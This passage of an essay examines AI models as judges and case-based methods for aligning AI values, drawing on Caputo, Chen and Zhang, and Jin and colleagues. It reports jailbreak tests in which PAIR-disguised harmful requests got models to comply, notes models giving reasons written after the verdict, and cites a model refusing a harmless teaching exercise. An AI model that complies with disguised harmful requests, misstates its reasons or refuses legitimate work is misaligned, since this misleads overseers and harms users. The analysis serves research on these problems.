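The ten models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each of the 110 test cases had one justice on each side, so a model without profiles would be right exactly half the time. With profiles, average accuracy rose to 62 percent, and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 71 percent. The models were correct for 83 percent of the majority authors but only 41 percent of the dissenters. Profiles therefore moved the models towards the dissenter's answer, but usually not far enough for them to predict it.

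Without any profile, the models chose the majority's answer 91 percent of the time, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's older models scored 46 to 54 percent on disguised cases. Better models may explain part of the gap, but these were famous cases with undisguised facts, and their outcomes were probably in the training data. If so, the 91 percent overstates the models' legal skill, and the low score for dissenters partly reflects how hard it is for a model to argue against an outcome it has memorized.

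### Which part of a legal model would expose each failure

Language models wrote ordinary opinions in these experiments. If they had also had to supply a theory in Bench-Capon and Sartor's sense, different parts of it would have exposed different failures:

| Failure | What would expose it | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Different verdicts on the same question | Stated factors, if the runs disagree on whether a legal test is met; declared value preferences, if they rank interests differently | Everything, if nobody runs the model twice |
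| The better advocate wins | Stated factors and preferences, compared across advocates | Rhetoric that changes which factors the judge finds |
| The order of the arguments changes the verdict | The same comparison, because the parts of a theory have no order | Why the order had an effect |
| The judge ignores a relevant precedent | Cited precedents, checked against a search for similar cases | A precedent that the search also misses |
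| The judge ignores justice, or gives in to sympathy | Declared values and their ranking | Whether the ranking is right |
| The judge remembers the real outcome | Possibly an arbitrary preference, added to reach that outcome | A remembered outcome that the precedents happen to support |

*Young* shows how this could separate legal content from rhetoric, which Suttle and Lillis found hard to do. Suppose a model judge finds for the plaintiff, relying on *Keeble* to rank his livelihood above his lack of possession, but finds for the defendant when a different advocate represents him. If the second theory contains a new factor, that the defendant was also earning a living, the advocate may have won by pointing out a relevant fact, and few people would object.

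Suppose that both advocates made the same points, but the second made them more elegantly. With no new factor for the defendant, the judge could switch sides only by leaving out the plaintiff's livelihood or by deciding that reducing litigation matters more than productivity. The omission would be visible in the list of factors, and the preference would be visibly arbitrary because no precedent supports it. Either would give the plaintiff something specific to appeal against.

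The commercial speech case is less straightforward because some runs disagreed with others over whether the restriction went further than necessary. These runs could have listed the same values and ranked them the same way, so a declared value preference would not have revealed the disagreement. They disagreed about where to put a cut-off on a dimension, so the theory would need to state the cut-off as well as the factor.

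### Reasons written after the verdict

These checks assume that the theory influenced the decision. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* quotes Posner as saying of the reasons models give, in an April 2026 lecture, that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". Suttle and Lillis noticed that a judge occasionally named one side the winner when its own reasoning seemed to favor the other. A program could catch that mismatch by running the theory and comparing the result with the verdict, but it could not detect whether a model had picked the winner first and then written a theory to match.

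Such a theory would be easy to write. AGATHA automatically built theories for both sides of *Young*, and the expert in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study found sound analysis behind contradictory verdicts. For a close case, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Human judges may rationalise too, but colleagues can question them, and they have a record to defend.

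A researcher can test a model's declared theory by changing the facts. If the theory, T4b, is that the defendant won *Young* because he too was earning a living, the researcher can make him a holidaymaker instead and run the case again. Under T4b, the plaintiff should now win. If the verdict is still for the defendant, T4b did not produce the first verdict, or not by itself. None of these experiments on split decisions included such a test.

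The comparison with the older programs is also unfair to language models in one respect. A theory in CATE gives the same answer every time because a person has already read the cases, chosen the factors and set the preferences. Language models had to work from prose, which had caused trouble for SMILE too.

People who sort legal text into categories are not very consistent either. Two research assistants counted the separate arguments in 50 of Suttle and Lillis's texts and agreed on the number for only one of them. Zheng and colleagues' trained readers agreed 69 percent of the time when choosing among three options. If two analysts had independently prepared the same court file for a hand-built program, the program might also have produced different winners, but the inconsistency would have appeared in the analysts' work rather than in the program's.

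## Using decided cases to specify the values of AI systems

AI systems also have to choose between conflicting values outside lawsuits. A chatbot asked for code to attack a website, for example, has to weigh helping the user against preventing harm. Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values and intentions. Developers often write down principles and train a system to follow them. Some researchers want to add decided cases, because whoever applies a principle such as "be fair" still has to decide most of what it requires.

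### Two theories of law and two ways to train a model

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI models with judges. A judge extends past decisions to a new dispute, and a language model extends patterns in its training data to a new request. Several answers may fit those decisions or patterns equally well, so the judge and the model both need another way to choose. Caputo pairs two accounts of how judges choose with two methods of alignment.

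The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a judge should first discard interpretations that do not fit the most important precedents, then pick the remaining interpretation that shows the law in its best moral light. Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, also uses general principles to choose between candidate answers. The developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. An AI model uses these principles to compare pairs of answers, and the developers use its preferences to train the final system.

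Caputo likens Dworkin's test of fit to a model's initial training on a huge amount of text, and the judge's moral choice to the model's later training on principles. The first comparison is loose, because Dworkin's judge rejects an interpretation that expresses no principle of justice, even if it fits the precedents, whereas a model in initial training learns whatever patterns the text contains.

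Dworkin's judges also need higher-order principles to resolve conflicts, such as the principle that majority opinion should usually prevail but not over basic rights. Caputo thinks an AI constitution needs them too. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that Anthropic's original constitution gave little guidance on conflicts between its values. Anthropic has tried to fix this in a revised version.

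The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distrusts general theories. He argues that lawyers reason by analogy from decided cases and adopt principles only as broad as those cases require. People who disagree about justice can still agree on the outcome of a particular case and a narrow reason for it, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. The counterpart of this approach in AI is case-based alignment, which gives a model decided examples to extend to new requests.

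### How cases give content to "fair"

A model told only to be fair will apply whatever "fair" means in its training data. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model became good at detecting harm, but the researchers warned that they had left it to interpret the principle, and that the interpretation would vary with culture, language and era. Caputo argues that a set of decisions that people consider fair would give the word "fair" a more specific meaning. Developers could then better predict how a model will apply the word, because they chose the examples.

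Caputo concedes that the model still relies on its own understanding of fairness to find the pattern in the examples, which is a serious limitation. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy cannot tell from the act alone which features of it to copy. Sunstein similarly accepts that any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways, so an analogy to a precedent needs a theory of which similarities matter. CATO's list of factors supplies that theory, but a plain set of examples has no such list.

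Caputo therefore recommends both principles and cases. Members of the public would choose principles, and a language model would generate situations that test them. People would then decide these cases and explain their decisions. If people who had chosen different principles agreed about a case, it would become a fixed point for later analogies.

### Building a repository of cases

Caputo builds on two papers by researchers at the University of Washington, with whom he has since begun to collaborate. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe how to assemble cases for an AI system that people ask for legal advice:

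1. The researchers collected 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum. One came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells data about its players.
2. Twenty legal experts met in six workshops. They considered which of five types of response would be appropriate, from a refusal to a detailed answer, and explained what their choice depended on. For the game company, it depended on whether any players were minors and on which states the company operated in, among other things.
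3. GPT-4 rewrote the questions to vary these aspects. In one new version, the company's advertisers also collect data and share it with the company.
4. Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be, and they correct cases that make no sense.

Feng and colleagues call the aspects "dimensions", but unlike HYPO's, they need not run from better to worse for one side. For example, the kind of data a company collects may change the best response without being more or less favourable to anyone. The public's ratings might reveal such a direction for some of them. The paper proposes a process but does not test whether a repository changes how a model behaves.

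### Deciding by past decisions

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a way of using past decisions to decide new items. For each new item, a program finds the 15 past items with the most similar text. A person or a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) marks which of these are relevant precedents, and the most common decision among the relevant ones becomes the answer. In a tie, the program follows the precedent most similar to the new item.

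One task was to decide whether to remove comments from three Reddit forums. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as judged by people who had seen toxic posts online. Chen and Zhang divided these people by whether anyone had targeted them with such posts. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the forum's moderators had actually done, or the group's average rating rounded to a whole number. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the method was than decisions based on written guidelines:

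| Group | Gain when people decided | Gain when GPT-4 Turbo decided |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus forum | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games forum | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| "Am I the Asshole" forum | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters never targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These gains are large, but some of the tests were small. The 23.3-point gain for people judging the Coronavirus forum is based on only ten comments.

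Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants for their own decision after they had read the past cases. These free decisions were significantly better than decisions based on guidelines in only one of the five groups, "Am I the Asshole". In the other four, reading the precedents did not clearly help unless the participants had to follow the ones they had marked.

The experiment measured how well the method reproduces a group's decisions, not whether those decisions are good. If a forum's moderators were biased, the method would reproduce their bias more closely than applying the guidelines would.

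The method also differs from legal reasoning in ways that matter for a judge. The prompt gave GPT-4 Turbo the moderators' decision in each past case before asking whether the case was relevant, so the model could have picked precedents to suit an outcome. When precedents conflict, the program takes a vote, and two loosely similar cases can outvote a very close one. If the model marks no past case as relevant, the program follows the most similar one, so it never reports that the precedents leave a question open.

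### Training a model on cases

When Caputo wrote his essay, the Washington team had not yet used cases to train a language model. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) later trained small open models using a similar approach. They give the example of a teacher who wants students to practise attacking a simple website set up for the course. A model that follows a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse, though the exercise is harmless.

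Jin and colleagues compared a long list of safety rules with a short instruction accompanied by example cases. They tried each as a prompt and as a basis for training. They also developed a method called CADA, which uses the short instruction and cases and rewards the model for reasoning before it refuses a harmful request. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests that an automated attack, PAIR, had disguised:

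| Method | LLaMA-3-8B (%) | Deepthought-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added instructions or training | 44 | 84 |
| Prompt with long rules | 78 | 56 |
| Prompt with short rules and cases | 72 | 48 |
| Training with long rules | 38 | 80 |
| Training with short rules and cases | 30 | 79 |
| CADA | 20 | 76 |

CADA also slightly increased the share of harmless requests that the models answered, from 88.0 to 89.1 percent for LLaMA and from 88.8 to 91.2 percent for Deepthought.

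Cases did better than long rules in every comparison, but the versions with cases also had much shorter rules. Jin and colleagues did not test short rules alone, so the shorter rules may explain some or all of the difference. They also did not use CADA's reward method to train a model with the long rules. LLaMA was easier to attack when prompted with cases than when given no instructions.

CADA's training also lacked hard cases. Every request came from a collection of harmful ones, so refusing was always correct, and any reasoning before the refusal earned the full reward. A model could do well without learning to compare a request with a precedent or to choose between values.

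### An invented example: privacy against safety

None of these methods records which values a decision served. The following invented example shows what Bench-Capon and Sartor's model could add. An assistant app stores its users' messages, locations and health notes. Other people sometimes ask it for information about a user because they fear for their safety. A panel has decided three such requests:

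| Request | Factors for withholding | Factors for disclosing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A colleague asks whether a user has told the app of plans to attack her | Private messages (privacy) | Threat of violence (safety) | Disclose |
| 2. A flatmate asks whether a user has an infection she may have caught; the app had promised the user secrecy | Health notes (privacy), promise of secrecy (trust) | Risk of infection (safety) | Withhold |
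| 3. A friend asks where a user is, because he drove off with her insulin in his car | Location (privacy) | Urgent need for medicine (safety) | Disclose |

Preferences-from-case, the step that infers a ranking from an outcome, ranks safety above privacy in both request 1 and request 3. In request 2, privacy and trust together outranked safety. Privacy alone could not have outranked safety without contradicting the other two decisions, so the promise must have mattered. The decisions do not show whether the promise would have been enough by itself.

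Now suppose a user who is planning repairs tells the app that they have disabled the smoke alarms in their building, and a neighbour in the same building asks the app whether the user has done so. The factors are details of the user's home (privacy) and a risk of fire (safety). No decided request has either factor, so a method that matches factors finds no precedent, but the ranking of values still favours disclosure.

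If the app had also promised this user secrecy, however, the ranking from request 2 would require it to withhold the information and leave the neighbours at risk. Many people would object that a fire could kill everyone in the building, whereas the flatmate's infection may have been mild. The ranking cannot account for this difference in severity, just as it could not distinguish a few marks on the beach from a bulldozed beach.

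Chen and Zhang's method would lead to disclosure of the information by two votes to one if all three requests counted as relevant. That seems the better result, but the vote does not reflect that only request 2 involved a promise.

### What courts have that labelled examples may lack

The panel may have decided request 2 because of the promise or because the infection was mild. A court would normally publish an opinion that helps show which, while a table of labels gives only the outcome. Chen and Zhang left out written reasons because they take a lot of work.

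Courts can also correct mistakes through appeals and overruling, whereas Chen and Zhang treat every past decision as reliable, so a mistaken one still counts. A court's decisions bind people because a legal system gives it that power. Forum moderators have limited power of this kind over their own forums, but the people who rated toxic posts had none, since they were only giving opinions.

One reply is that written principles, the usual alternative, are no better. Kolt and colleagues point out that companies write most of the principles their AI systems follow, with little public input. This criticism is fair, but it does not give authority to a set of examples.

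Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to draw on law itself, which democracies ideally make through public, accountable institutions. They see compliance with the law as a minimum and expect other methods to add to it. Many choices an assistant faces go beyond that minimum, because the law permits either answer.

*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes filling the institutional gap with an AI Court, which would build up case law under a publicly made constitution. Developers of the largest models would have to train those models on the constitution and the case law. The court could give examples legal force only within its jurisdiction, so a model with users in many countries might have to follow several conflicting bodies of case law.

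Caputo suggests that the public oversee the analogies a model draws. When the US Congress disagrees with how a court has extended a statute, it can pass a new law. Similarly, people could reject a model's comparison between two cases, and the model would take the correction into account later. They would need to see which comparison the model had relied on.

Another approach borrows from how courts read statutes rather than how they follow precedents. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives models instructions for interpreting rules, based on those judges use, and repeatedly rewrites ambiguous rules until models apply them more consistently. Both methods showed early promise in its experiments. Clearer rules would leave less for cases to settle, but someone would still need the authority to write them.

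### Whose decisions should count

Feng and colleagues have experts identify what matters in a case and the public judge the responses. Caputo objects that the experts narrow the possible meanings before anyone else takes part. He would let a language model vary the cases freely to find out which similarities people care about.

This would remove one bias but might introduce another, because the model's training would influence which variations it generates. It would also lose some useful knowledge. A lawyer knows that the age of a game's players can change which privacy laws apply, but most of the public may not. Experts could propose dimensions without making the final decision, and the public could add others.

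The choice of which people to consult also matters. Chen and Zhang separated the ratings of people who had been targets of toxic posts from everyone else's, because earlier research found that such groups rate posts differently. An AI system that serves both groups has to follow one of them, find a compromise, or behave differently for different users. Even within a group, an average rating can hide a minority that strongly disagrees.

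Agreement on a case can also be misleading. Two members of the invented panel might both vote to tell the friend where her insulin is, one because she thinks safety generally outranks privacy, the other because she thinks a man who drives off with someone's medicine loses his claim to privacy. Sunstein would call this an incompletely theorized agreement. If the developers inferred from the votes that safety outranks privacy, they would attribute to both members a ranking that only one of them holds, and the app would then apply it to the neighbour's request. The developers could ask the panel to approve the ranking first, but its members would then have to resolve the disagreement they had avoided by deciding case by case.
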